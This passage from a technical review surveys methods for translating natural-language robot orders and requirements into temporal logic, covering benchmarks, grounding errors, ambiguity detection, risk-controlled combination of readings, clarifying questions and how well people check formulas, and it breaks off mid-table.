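Those examples can also determine how LTLGUARD interprets an ambiguous sentence. "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually" may apply when both a and b are false, or when at least one of them is. LTLGUARD produced the reading used in a near-identical stored example, but produced the other reading when that example was absent. When the researchers changed the formula stored with the example, the output changed too. The people who choose the examples therefore fix interpretations in advance, much as ACE's designers did, but users have no published list of rules to consult.

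### Answering a fixed list of questions

Schön and colleagues asked whether a translator needs to generate text at all. Their method, from November 2026, uses a classifier, a model that reads an order and a question and picks one of several given answers. For the street order, four questions are enough:

| Question | Answer | Part of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a place the robot must visit? | Yes | F … |
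| Which place? | `street_5` | F `street_5` |
| Is there a place the robot must never enter? | Yes | G ¬ … |
| Which place? | `parking_lot_2` | G ¬`parking_lot_2` |

A fixed program, the renderer, then joins the parts with ∧. It has a formula for every combination of answers, so the result is always well formed. An engineer designs the catalogue of questions for the particular robot, using pattern collections such as those of Dwyer and of Menghi and colleagues.

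Schön and colleagues build the questions into the classifier, which answers all of them in a single pass, because a catalogue may have dozens and asking them one at a time would be slow. The model has about 420 million parameters, tiny by current standards. It takes about a twentieth of a second per order on an old laptop and about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer the size of a bank card. A robot can run the model onboard and translate orders without a network connection.

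A fixed catalogue cannot anticipate every way of putting one condition inside another. Consider "Whenever you are at street 5, keep away from parking lot 2 until you reach house 4":

G (`street_5` → (¬`parking_lot_2` U `house_4`)).

For such orders, the researchers have a second version that builds the formula from the outside in. In each pass, it chooses a symbol for every open position. Here it takes five passes, picking G, then →, then `street_5` and U, then ¬ and `house_4`, and finally `parking_lot_2`. An early mistake is hard to recover from, because later choices only fill in the structure that earlier ones set up.

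Both versions can produce a valid but useless formula. If the classifier finds no pattern in an order, the renderer returns the formula "true", which every trace satisfies. A robot could stay at its charger and still satisfy the specification. Schön and colleagues chose this output only so that there would always be a formula, and a deployed system would do better to report that it found no pattern.

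### How accurate the translators are

Schön and colleagues compared their method with language models on three benchmarks, counting a translation as correct if it accepts exactly the same traces as the reference formula.

*Open APs* has 678 commands for a robot that visits numbered places, carries objects and takes photos. The commands come from *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025), whose own translator asks a language model a series of questions and requests help when the model is too uncertain. *Unseen Patterns* uses nested formulas about five coloured regions, and no test formula has the same operator structure as a training formula. *Mine Rover* has 599 commands, all built from eleven families of patterns, for a robot that inspects a mine.

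| Translator | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Question-based local translator | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Best small language model, trained for the task | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Best small language model, prompted only | 57.5% | 38.0% | 33.7% |

The first two run in remote data centers, and each was run only once. GPT-6 Astra might well do better with more reasoning effort. The local translator does nearly as well as they do on the mine commands and clearly worse on the other two benchmarks.

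Even the best-scoring method in the table mistranslates about one command in 36, so many designs have the user confirm the formula before the robot moves.

### Why nested, unfamiliar patterns are hardest

The two large models and the local translator all did worst on Unseen Patterns. Its formulas come from *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026). The team suspected that earlier benchmarks were too easy. One of them, on which models had reported accuracies of 95 to 100 percent, had only 43 formula templates. Bayat and colleagues used a program to generate random formulas, turned each into stiff but exact English by fixed rules, and asked three language models to paraphrase the result. This gave 1,475 formulas with four English versions each. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, translated 69 percent correctly.

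Accuracy fell as formulas grew larger and as their temporal operators became more deeply nested. It fell most steeply with the size of the formula's automaton, a machine that reads a trace and keeps track of what the formula still requires. The length of the English sentence mattered little once the researchers had accounted for these measures. A long order with a simple formula therefore tends to be easier to translate than a short one with a nested formula.

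One likely reason is that small chances of error add up across a formula. The formula about street 5, parking lot 2 and house 4 has seven symbols. A translator that chose each symbol correctly 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, would get all seven right only about 70 percent of the time (0.95⁷). When the pattern is unfamiliar, the translator also has to work out how the pieces fit together, instead of reproducing a structure it has seen many times.

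The errors Schön and colleagues examined support this. When they trained their translator only on Bayat and colleagues' sentences, its accuracy was 44.1 percent, and in the run they analysed, 96 percent of its mistakes had the wrong operator structure, not just a wrong colour. Accuracy rose to 66.3 percent after they added about 23,000 generated sentences, which had more varied structures and did not match any test formula.

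These scores are poor estimates of how often a robot would misunderstand ordinary orders. Random formulas include many that nobody would want a robot to follow, and the English was also unreliable. Bayat and colleagues had people review the paraphrases that every model had failed on, and they rewrote 29.3 percent of all paraphrases. The models' average scores then rose by about ten percentage points. Nobody reviewed the paraphrases for which at least one model's translation had been marked correct, so some faulty ones may remain.

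### What the benchmarks cannot show about narrow command sets

A narrow set of commands plausibly makes translation reliable, but the high scores on Mine Rover don't establish this, because the three benchmarks differ in several ways at once.

| | Open APs | Unseen Patterns | Mine Rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Numbered places and objects, extracted from each order | Five colours | 36 fixed propositions |
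| Patterns | Eight, in combination | Nested, with new structures | Eleven families, up to three per command |
| Training sentences for the local translator | 15,000, generated separately from the test orders | About 28,000, with different structures from the test | About 22,000, from the same families as the test |

Unseen Patterns has the smallest vocabulary but the lowest scores, so a small vocabulary is not enough to make translation accurate. Mine Rover's training and test commands are much more alike than those of the other two benchmarks, which could explain much of the local translator's success there. But this similarity can't explain why Claude Opus 5.5, which had no such training, still did best on Mine Rover. The mine commands may just be easier to translate.

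A better experiment would keep the robot, the vocabulary and the source of the sentences the same and change only the number of permitted patterns. Mine Rover does offer a cleaner comparison for wording. Its local translator scored about 99 percent on commands that a language model had not paraphrased and 95.4 percent on those it had. Natural variation in phrasing lowers accuracy even when the set of possible meanings stays fixed.

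### The limit set by the expressible range

A translator's expressible range puts a ceiling on its accuracy, and the proof that Schön and colleagues give is short. Let E be the event that the range contains a formula equivalent to the one the speaker intended. The translator can be correct only if E occurs, so

P(correct) = P(correct and E) = P(E) × P(correct | E) ≤ P(E).

The last step holds because P(correct | E), a probability, cannot exceed 1. The researchers compare the situation to a multiple-choice question that nobody can answer correctly because the right answer is not listed.

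In the equation, P(E) is about 99.4 percent on Open APs, because the catalogue could express 674 of the 678 reference formulas. One of the four exceptions forbids picking up a certain bottle at a certain house but allows picking it up elsewhere or being at the house without picking it up. Overall accuracy was 80.0 percent, so P(correct | E) must be about 0.800 / 0.994, or 80.5 percent. Nearly all the errors were wrong answers to the questions in the catalogue, so adding patterns would barely help on this benchmark, while better training might help a lot.

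The coverage figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers designed the catalogue after looking at the reference formulas. For Mine Rover, P(E) is necessarily 100 percent because they generated every command from the catalogue's own patterns, whereas a real operator would eventually give a command those patterns don't cover.

The hospital order shows how this could happen. In the pattern library that Schön and colleagues draw on, the formula for "avoid until" uses strong until. A catalogue limited to that library could include ¬`ward` U `ok` but no equivalent of ¬`ward` W `ok`, so the robot would fail its task on any day when no nurse spoke to it. If one order in five needed the missing pattern, accuracy could not exceed 80 percent no matter how good the classifier was. An engineer who noticed the gap could easily add the pattern, but the translator would give no warning, because it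 always returns some formula from its range.

A large language model that writes LTL freely has almost no such ceiling, because it can output practically any formula, but it can also go wrong in many more ways. Limiting a system to a narrow range of formulas rules out wrong answers along with some right ones. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often people give orders that fall outside that range.

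### The right formula about the wrong room

Suppose the hospital worker wants the samples delivered to the pathology lab, and the translator gets the pattern right but grounds "the lab" in the blood lab. The formula is well formed and its logic is correct, but the robot will take the samples to the wrong lab.

For years, most evaluations missed such errors because they scored formulas that still contained placeholders. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLTL-Bench to measure them. The benchmark has a defined list of things and actions for each of three settings, and its wording is deliberately indirect. In the warehouse, "long chair" means `bench`, and "glass for alcoholic beverage" means `wine_glass`. In the rescue setting, "stay away from the active gas leak" is an action, `avoid(active_gas_leak)`, although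 "stay away from" usually calls for G ¬.

The researchers tested several systems on each step. The table gives the best score in each setting:

| Step | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the right phrases (average overlap) | 94.4% | 96.6% | 93.1% |
| Translating the pattern | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grounding a single placeholder | 82.3% | 69.5% | 34.4% |
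| Grounding all placeholders in an order | 68.6% | 51.4% | 13.0% |
| All steps together | 54.4% | 60.1% | 46.2% |

Pattern translation looks solved here, but the test is easy because it has only 43 templates. The systems fail at grounding, especially in the warehouse.

The last row is puzzling, because a system that grounds all the placeholders in only 13 percent of warehouse orders should not get 46 percent of the formulas right. The figures in that row are almost identical to those from another test in the paper, in which a formula passes if it accepts one sample trace and rejects another. A wrongly grounded formula can pass this test. For example, if the order is that the robot must always be delivering a bench, waiting or looking for a wine glass, and the translator writes `cup` for `wine_glass`, the formula still accepts a trace in which the robot waits throughout and rejects one in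 which it does none of these things. If the last row comes from this test, the true end-to-end scores are lower.

The same group then built a system to fix the problem, described in *GinSign* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025). The system grounds each phrase in two stages. A small classifier first picks the action, such as `deliver`. The robot's formal vocabulary specifies that `deliver` takes an item and a location, so the classifier then chooses one entry from the list of items and one from the list of locations. Suppose there are 5 actions and 40 items, and the locations are 20 rooms. A program that picked a complete delivery in one step would choose from 800 combinations of item and room, while the two-stage system chooses from lists of 5, 40 and 20. The system also cannot produce a formula that puts a room where `deliver` requires an item.

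| Measure | Search and rescue | Traffic lights | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GinSign, choosing the action (F1) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GinSign, choosing the item or place (F1) | 91.1% | 97.9% | 94.2% |
| GinSign, whole formula | 93.4% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| Lang2LTL, whole formula | 59.0% | 73.6% | 38.8% |

The first two rows report F1, which penalises both missed and wrong answers. They are not directly comparable with the other rows because F1 is not the share of orders translated correctly. Lang2LTL and GinSign both got 100 percent of the patterns right before grounding, so they would have scored equally on a test of that step alone. After grounding, Lang2LTL got more than 60 percent of the warehouse orders wrong.

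For a robot in a new building, GinSign's advantage is smaller than the table suggests. When English and colleagues trained it on two of the settings and tested it on the third, its F1 for items and places fell to between 61 and 73 percent. They have tested it only on VLTL-Bench, and it assumes that the list of things in the robot's world is fixed.

An order can also be hard to translate when it names only a few places. Bayat and colleagues turned some of their abstract formulas into instructions for a vehicle that moves among five coloured regions, and Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy fell from about 68 to 48 percent. The phrasing probably caused more errors than the colours did, since an order may express the same proposition as "reach", "stay in" or "be in" a region. Newer models seem to do better. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 74.0 percent on Unseen Patterns, which draws on the same collection, though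 the prompt and selection of sentences were different.

GinSign's design also hides one kind of mistake. It chooses only from the list of real locations, so even its wrong answers are plausible. If the worker says "the lab" and the hospital has two, GinSign returns whichever entry its classifier scores highest, and the formula doesn't show that there was a choice.

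## When an order has several readings: ask, combine them, or decline

GinSign returns one lab even when the hospital has two, and most translators likewise return one formula for an order with several readings. A system that detects the other readings can ask the speaker which one she meant, look for behavior that satisfies all of them, or decline to act.

### Two readings of "unless"

The hospital worker told the robot to stay out of the ward "unless a nurse says it is fine". Two formulas are plausible translations:

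- **Reading A:** ¬`ward` W `ok`. The robot stays out until a nurse first gives permission, and that one permission opens the ward for good.
- **Reading B:** G (`ward` → `ok`). A nurse has to be giving permission at every moment the robot is inside.

B implies A, which means that every trace satisfying B also satisfies A. If no nurse ever gives permission, B keeps the robot out at every moment, as A requires. If a nurse first gives permission at moment *k*, `ok` is false at every earlier moment, so B keeps the robot out before *k*, and A requires nothing more. A does not imply B, because only A lets the robot stay in the ward after permission has ended.

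If the worker wanted each permission to last an hour, her rule is stricter than A and looser than B. A robot that follows B will still obey her, so B is the cautious choice when nobody knows how long permission should last. But B may make the ward useless as a route. Crossing it takes more than a moment, so if a nurse said "fine" once and walked away, the robot would be violating B halfway across. A robot that can't count on continued permission would have to stay out.

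### Detecting several readings

A program must detect an ambiguity before it can ask about it. One way is to have a language model translate the same order repeatedly, say ten times, because the resulting formulas often differ. A solver, which is a program that can decide whether two formulas are logically equivalent, then groups the equivalent ones. It puts G (`ward` → `ok`) and ¬F (`ward` ∧ ¬`ok`) in the same group, because both accept exactly the traces in which the robot is never in the ward without permission. It puts A and B in different groups.

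Semantic entropy measures how widely the translations are spread over the groups. If a share *pᵢ* of them falls in group *i*, the entropy is

H = −Σ *pᵢ* log₂ *pᵢ*.

Ten translations in one group give an entropy of 0. Seven translations for A and three for B give −(0.7 log₂ 0.7 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3), or about 0.88. Ten translations that all differ in meaning give log₂ 10, or about 3.32.

Kiro, the AWS programming tool that writes EARS requirements, gained a check of this kind in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Kiro's *Requirements analysis* describes two adjustable entropy thresholds. Below the lower one, the tool accepts a formula from the largest group. Above the higher one, it discards the translations, and someone has to reword the requirement. In between, it finds where the two leading formulas disagree and asks a question with two answers, one that keeps the requirement as it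 is and one that changes it. For the requirement "remove the record", it asks whether the record should be gone entirely or marked as deleted and kept for audits.

A question with only two answers may omit the one the user meant. If the tool asked the hospital worker whether permission lasts for a moment or forever, and she meant one visit, neither answer would be right. Kiro also lets a language model answer on the user's behalf, in which case a machine again chooses the reading.

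The check also misses some choices because a language model first rewrites vague requirements. In one of Kiro's examples, the model changes "remove the Property record" to only hiding the record from users, because another requirement is to keep records for audits. That is a sensible guess, but the model makes it before the tool measures any entropy.

*Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) applied a similar check to 64 requirements for hemodialysis, a treatment in which a machine filters a patient's blood. The solver compared five translations of each requirement and found conflicting meanings in 12 requirements. After a round of clarification guided by those conflicts, it found none. The clarified text evidently leads the model to one formula per requirement, but agreement among translations can't confirm that the engineers wanted that formula.

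### Consistent translations that are wrong

If a model always translates "unless" as A, ten translations will have an entropy of 0, so the worker will get no question. Collecting more translations from the same model won't help.

In *SCP-NL2TL*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 translate each order into STL five times. When the translations disagreed, 77.8 percent were wrong, so disagreement is a useful warning. But when they agreed, 37.5 percent were still wrong. Some of these errors may come from the benchmark, which pairs 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas. A translator that gives the same answer each time such an instruction appears will be marked wrong at least once.

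Wang and colleagues therefore add a second signal. One language model translates the formula back into English, and another compares the result with the original order. On the STL orders, when only disagreement was used, a wrong translation scored as more suspicious than a correct one about 66 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Using both signals raised this to about 71 percent, which is still a weak basis for letting a robot act.

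Another approach derives the readings from the sentence's grammar. Fushimi and colleagues keep the different ways of parsing an order, convert each into STL and merge duplicate formulas. They then score the plausibility of each remaining formula by adding up the support from every parse that leads to it. This could reveal a reading that a language model rarely produces. However, the method targets ambiguities of sentence structure, and A and B differ over the meaning of a single word.

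### Choosing by strictness

Using the most common reading is the simplest policy when a system finds several, but it doesn't account for how much harm that reading would do if it were wrong. Acar and Goldweber (2026), in *Safe Autoformalization*, instead order the readings by logical strength. They call a formula safe to enforce if it permits nothing that the intended order forbids, and safe to rely on if it assumes no more than the intended order guarantees. Between A and B, the robot's controller should enforce B, while staff who plan around the robot's behavior should rely only on A.

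Their method starts with the strictest formulas and moves to looser ones. At each step, a solver computes exactly which cases the looser formula would add. Moving from B to A adds the traces that satisfy A ∧ ¬B, in which a nurse has given permission at some point but the robot is later in the ward without it. A language model then judges whether the order, in its context, allows those cases. If so, the search moves on to A, and otherwise it stays at B. Because a mistaken "yes" may let the robot break the order, while a mistaken "no" gives it a stricter rule than it needs, the researchers repeat each question and move on only if a majority of the answers are "yes".

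A second search starts with the loosest formulas and looks for the strongest one that the order guarantees. If the two searches stop at different formulas, the difference between them shows what to ask. For the hospital order, a good question would be "How long may the robot use the ward after a nurse says it is fine?" The worker could answer "an hour", although neither formula contains that limit.

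Acar and Goldweber tested the method on 20 security rules for AWS systems, and experts judged the results. Every formula the method chose was safe to enforce, whereas the most common reading was unsafe in five cases. The step-by-step comparison seems to matter, because when the same model judged each formula against the whole rule, it made an unsafe choice in five cases and rejected every formula in six more.

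The method can still fail if the model wrongly answers "yes". In another 152 cases, the researchers confirmed three unsafe choices, but there may be more because they inspected only cases that a language model had flagged. The implementation also assumes that the strictest formulas are strict enough, which was false in ten of the 152 cases.

### Combining readings under a risk limit

Bayat and Jungers (2026), in *NL2RCtrl*, have the robot satisfy several readings at once. Their system handles an order in four steps:

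1. A language model translates the order ten times. The system drops formulas that are malformed, contain unknown propositions or cannot be true on any trace.
2. It groups the equivalent formulas and ranks the groups by size.
3. It takes one formula from each of the *k* largest groups and joins them with ∧.
4. It tries to compute a controller for the combined formula, and declines the order if it can't.

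The combined formula only has to imply the intended one, not match it exactly, because a robot that satisfies the combination will then satisfy the intended order too. If the two largest groups contain A and B, the combination is equivalent to B, because B implies A. A larger *k* makes the robot more cautious but also makes it more likely that no controller exists.

The system sets *k* in advance by conformal risk control, a statistical method that needs a calibration set, here a collection of orders with known intended formulas. For each *k*, the system counts the errors *Lₖ*, which are orders for which it would issue a controller even though the combined formula doesn't imply the intended one. For *n* calibration orders and a risk limit α, it picks the smallest *k* for which

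(*Lₖ* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

Adding 1 to the errors counts the new order, whose outcome is unknown, as an error. If no *k* passes, the system declines every order.

Bayat and Jungers tried this with a vehicle that moves among coloured regions, using 300 intended formulas for calibration and 826 others for testing. Each formula had several English versions, and they averaged the errors over these versions, so *Lₖ* need not be a whole number. For a 15 percent limit, *Lₖ* can be at most 0.15 × 301 − 1, or 44.15, and the smallest *k* that met this condition was 3. For a 10 percent limit, *Lₖ* can be at most 29.1, and no *k* from 1 to 10 met that condition.

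| Method | Risk limit | Controller issued for a formula that doesn't imply the intended one | Controller issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | None | 22.68% | 88.54% |
| Combined readings | 25% | 22.89% | 89.54% |
| Combined readings | 20% | 16.40% | 86.33% |
| Combined readings | 15% | 13.49% | 84.55% |
| Combined readings | 10% | 0% | 0% |

At the 15 percent limit, the system made about two-fifths fewer errors than a single translation, and the share of orders for which it issued controllers was only four percentage points lower. At the 10 percent limit, it met its target by issuing no controllers.

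### What the risk limit covers

The limit applies to errors as a share of all orders, including those the system declines. Someone watching a robot set off will care more about the error rate among accepted orders. At the 15 percent setting, that rate was 13.49 / 84.55, or about 16 percent, above the limit. A system could decline 85 percent of orders, get all the others wrong and still satisfy a 15 percent limit. However, the measured error rates may be somewhat too high, because a controller can happen to obey the intended order even when its formula doesn't guarantee it.

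The limit also depends on exchangeability, the assumption that shuffling the calibration orders and the new order, together with the model's translations of them, wouldn't change their joint probability. In practice, the new order has to come from the same source as the old ones. A hospital that calibrates on routine deliveries can't expect the limit to hold for emergencies, or after it switches to a different language model. Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to an average over many orders and calibration sets and doesn't guarantee anything about a particular order.

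Wang and colleagues use conformal risk control more simply. Their system accepts a formula unchanged, and only if its score for disagreement and back-translation is good enough. With a 10 percent risk limit, it accepted about 35 percent of GPT-5.2's STL translations. It accepted none of the translations of LTL orders, more than half of which were wrong. A separate filter declines orders whose wording is unlike the calibration set, but it misses some mismatches. When the researchers calibrated on their most complex STL orders and tested on those of intermediate complexity, 15.1 percent of all orders led to an accepted wrong formula, with or without the filter.

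### When combining goes wrong

Combining readings works well for prohibitions. If the robot can reach the lab without entering the ward, it satisfies both A and B, so nobody has to clarify what "unless" meant.

Tasks are different. Suppose half of the translations of the delivery order name the pathology lab and half name the blood lab. Let `path` mean that the samples are in the pathology lab and `blood` that they are in the blood lab. The combined formula contains

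F `path` ∧ F `blood`,

so the robot will take the samples to one lab, pick them up again and take them to the other. The worker asked for one delivery. By the researchers' definition this is still a success, because the combined formula implies the intended one whichever lab she meant. But staff at the first lab may already have opened the samples.

A stricter translation would avoid the double delivery. If each reading requires the samples to stay where they arrive, the combination becomes F G `path` ∧ F G `blood`. The samples can't stay in both labs, so no controller can satisfy the formula and the system declines the order.

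Bayat and Jungers do not report how often their vehicle made an unnecessary trip. Combining all the readings produced a contradiction, a formula that no trace can satisfy, for fewer than 1 percent of orders. That low rate is little evidence about unnecessary trips, because a combination that adds a trip, such as F `path` ∧ F `blood`, isn't contradictory.

Combining also can't restore a requirement that every translation leaves out. As *k* rose from 1 to 10, the share of orders for which the combined formula could be satisfied and implied the intended one rose from 72.61 to 82.22 percent. On VLTL-Bench, the benchmark with indirect wording, the share rose only from 80.95 to 83.33 percent. In most of the remaining cases, the formula combined from ten translations didn't guarantee what the speaker had asked for.

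A robot could therefore combine the readings of a prohibition when it can still do its job under all of them, and ask which reading is meant when the order is a task. If nobody can answer, it can decline. The statistical methods don't count a declined order as an error, but a hospital may lose samples that nobody delivers.

### When clarifying questions help

The translator of Sundarsingh and colleagues asks for help while it builds the formula. At each step, it uses a statistical method called conformal prediction to find a set of symbols likely to contain the correct next one. If the set contains several symbols, a second language model produces its own set, and the system keeps the symbols that appear in both. It consults the user only if several remain. In one comparison, the second model reduced the share of formulas that needed the user's help from 36.5 to 4 percent. But the user then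 has to choose among pieces of a formula, and a nurse, for example, may not know whether she wants "always" or "until".

Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, ask in English instead. Their system looks first for missing or imprecise details and then for multiple meanings, and rewrites the requirement after each answer. One requirement says that if signal *x₁* exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, signal *x₂* "will decrease for the next 30 seconds". The system asks how much *x₂* should decrease, and the user replies 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds start, and the user replies that they start when *x₁* first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

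F[10,150] (*x₁* > 0.2) → G[0,30] (*x₂* < 0.5).

Both questions are good, but the formula encodes both answers incorrectly, so the translation step can evidently lose information gained by asking. The formula requires *x₂* to be below 0.5, not to fall by 0.5. It also applies this limit to the first 30 seconds of the whole run, whenever *x₁* exceeds 0.2.

The system still did better than translators that ask no questions. On two benchmarks, 67 and 71 percent of the symbols in its formulas matched the reference, compared with 53 and 57 percent for the best earlier translator. But asking questions was not enough by itself. When Fang and colleagues had five general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, find the problems and write the questions unaided, all five improved on one benchmark but got worse on the other.

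A likely reason is that these models were poor at recognising ambiguity. Their accuracy on a test set was between 43 and 55 percent, while computer science students scored 72 percent and the specially trained detector in *ClarifySTL* scored 93 percent. The detector had an advantage because GPT-4o had used the same methods to create the ambiguous sentences for training and testing.

Ten people with at least three years' experience of STL gave the answers, standing in for the people who wrote the requirements. They averaged 3.7 rounds per requirement. A hospital worker would probably find that too many for a single delivery, but it might be worthwhile for a standing rule about the ward.

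*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) measured how asking questions about 189 programming tasks affected the correctness of their formal specifications. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked up to three or up to ten questions about each task and wrote a clarified description. A language model then translated the description into Lean, a formal language whose specifications a program can check. The table shows the share of correct specifications for each translating model.

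| Translating model | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.3% | 57.7% | 56.1% |
| GPT-5.6 | 59.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59.8% | 64.6% | 64.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.5% | 64.0% | 60.3% |

The gain for GPT-5.6 is the clearest, with a 95 percent interval of about 0 to 12.7 percentage points. The intervals for the other three models include both gains and losses. Allowing ten questions instead of three never raised a total.

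With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the translator, fewer specifications were valid Lean after the questions, but a larger share of the valid ones were correct. This fits the *ClarifySTL* example, in which the questions brought out useful information that was then translated incorrectly. Most of the decline was in the postconditions, which state what must be true of a program's output.

In this experiment, a language model played the developer and answered the questions. It had the reference specification and test inputs, so it could look up the answer to almost anything. Allaham and colleagues warn that the results may not carry over to people. The hospital worker has no reference formula to consult. If the robot asks how long a nurse's permission lasts, the worker may have to decide on the spot, and a different worker might decide differently.

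## Getting the user to confirm the translation

A solver can prove that two formulas are equivalent, but it can't check whether they match what the hospital worker meant. Lahiri (2026) therefore argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. Many systems show the user the translation and ask whether it is right, which helps only if she understands it well enough to judge.

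### Sound and complete formulas

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines two properties that a correct formula needs. A formula is sound if it admits nothing unintended, and complete if it admits everything intended. The definitions concern the inputs and outputs of programs but carry over to traces. If *I* is the set of traces the speaker would allow and *M* is the set the formula accepts, the formula is sound when *M* ⊆ *I*, complete when *I* ⊆ *M*, and correct when *M* = *I*. If the order is ambiguous, *I* depends on which reading the speaker meant.

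Suppose the worker wants each permission to last an hour. Reading A of her order opens the ward for good after one permission, so it is complete but unsound. Reading B requires a nurse to be giving permission the whole time the robot is inside, so it is sound but incomplete.

She will probably notice the problem with B on her own, when the robot takes a long detour or reports that it can't deliver. She may not notice the problem with A until the robot drives into the ward at a bad time. A confirmation step is therefore most useful when it shows what a formula wrongly permits.

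Lahiri uses the two words the other way round. He calls a specification sound if it rejects no valid behavior, and complete if it rejects invalid behavior.

### How well people check formulas

*STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested whether people can check a formula by reading it. The 62 adult participants, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, each saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid. Every position came with a signal temporal logic specification for the blue team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plans would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it.

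On average, participants answered 45 percent correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. They tended to prefer the English, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. They usually judged valid specifications correctly but were usually wrong about those that allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Participants familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but they were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

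This task was harder than saying what a formula means, because participants had to work out which plans the formula allowed and how each would end. But a user checking whether a formula is sound has to do much the same work. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested this on anyone but its authors.

People do better when they only have to put a short formula into words. Greenman and colleagues measured this in their surveys on LTL, along with the reverse task of writing a formula for an English sentence:

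| Group | Wrong when turning a formula into English | Wrong when turning English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

Confirming a translation involves the easier of the two tasks, but even the researchers got about one formula in seven wrong. A common mistake was reading an "always" into a formula that has none. The formula `red` → X X X `red` means that if the red light is on at the first moment, it is on at the fourth. Four researchers and four of the students who thought aloud made this mistake with it. In the hospital, the same mistake could lead someone to approve ¬`ok` → ¬`ward` as the ward rule. Without a G in front, that formula applies only at the first moment, so the robot could enter without permission from the second moment on.

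Siu and colleagues reanalysed the questions in these surveys that asked people whether a trace satisfied a formula. Correct answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones, except in one group's answers about traces that violated the formula. This again suggests that people find it harder to spot a mismatch than to confirm a match.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later collected five sets of survey answers over three years for *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, and again found mistakes even among experts. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's checking through active learning, in which learners work on problems themselves, and titled their paper *STL: Still Tricky Logic (for System Validation, Even When Showing Your Work)*. Training may still help, and *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) presents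 teaching material built around the known misconceptions. But a hospital can't expect everyone who sends a robot to the lab to take a course in LTL first.

Researchers have tried several ways to make the check easier. They ask for different things from the user and have different blind spots:

| Method | What the user has to do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Editing partial translations | Read and correct pieces of a formula | A wrong piece that the user misreads |
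| Back-translation | Compare two English texts | A mistake that recurs on the way back |
| Reviewing places and steps | Check names and their order | How long a rule or a permission lasts |
| Comparing two formalizations | Nothing, unless they disagree | A mistake that occurs in both |
| Distinguishing traces | Judge an example | A meaning that no candidate formula has |

### Editing pieces of a formula

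*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023), an early tool of this kind, lets the user correct a translation piece by piece. A language model translates the order into a formula and lists which phrase each part of the formula came from. For "whenever *a* holds, *b* holds as well", the tool produced G (*a* ∧ *b*), which wrongly requires both to hold all the time. The user could change the entry for "*b* holds as well" to "→ *b*". The model then translated the sentence again with that correction and produced G (*a* → *b*).

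Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard to translate. Codex, an OpenAI model from the time, translated 16 of them (44.4 percent) correctly on the first attempt. After editing, 31 (86.1 percent) were correct, with an average of 1.4 rounds of translation per sentence. Cosler and colleagues made the edits themselves, so the 86.1 percent result reflects what is possible for people who read LTL fluently and already know the intended formula.

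Current models would need fewer corrections, but the user would still have to recognise a wrong piece of the translation and write a better one. For example, one expert wrote "Whenever *a* holds, *b* must hold in the next two steps," meaning that *b* must hold now or at the next step. The tool's translation required *b* exactly two steps later. Few hospital workers could write the correction, *b* ∨ X *b*.

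### Translating the formula back into English

Back-translation lets the user check a formula without reading it. A program turns the formula into English, and she compares the result with what she meant. This works only if the English describes the formula and not her original command.

A language model that has read the worker's order might describe reading A as "The robot stays out of the ward unless a nurse says it is fine." The worker will approve this sentence because it nearly repeats her order. A model that has seen only the formula has to write something like "The robot stays out until a nurse first gives permission, and after that it may enter at any time." If she wanted permission to last an hour, she can see from this description that reading A allows too much.

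*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with a second model in place of the user. One model describes a formal statement without seeing the requirement it came from. The other compares that description with the requirement, without seeing the formal statement. In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of a list, but the formal statement removes the last one. The first model's description mentions the last element, and the second model detects the conflict.

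The test set has 3,234 pairs, each with a requirement and a formal statement in one of four languages. Dafny is a language for specifying and checking programs, while Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are mainly for mathematical proofs. The researchers planted errors in some pairs. In others they rewrote the formal statement without changing its meaning, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The table shows the average of the share of faithful pairs accepted and the share of unfaithful pairs rejected, so random guessing would score 50.

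| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
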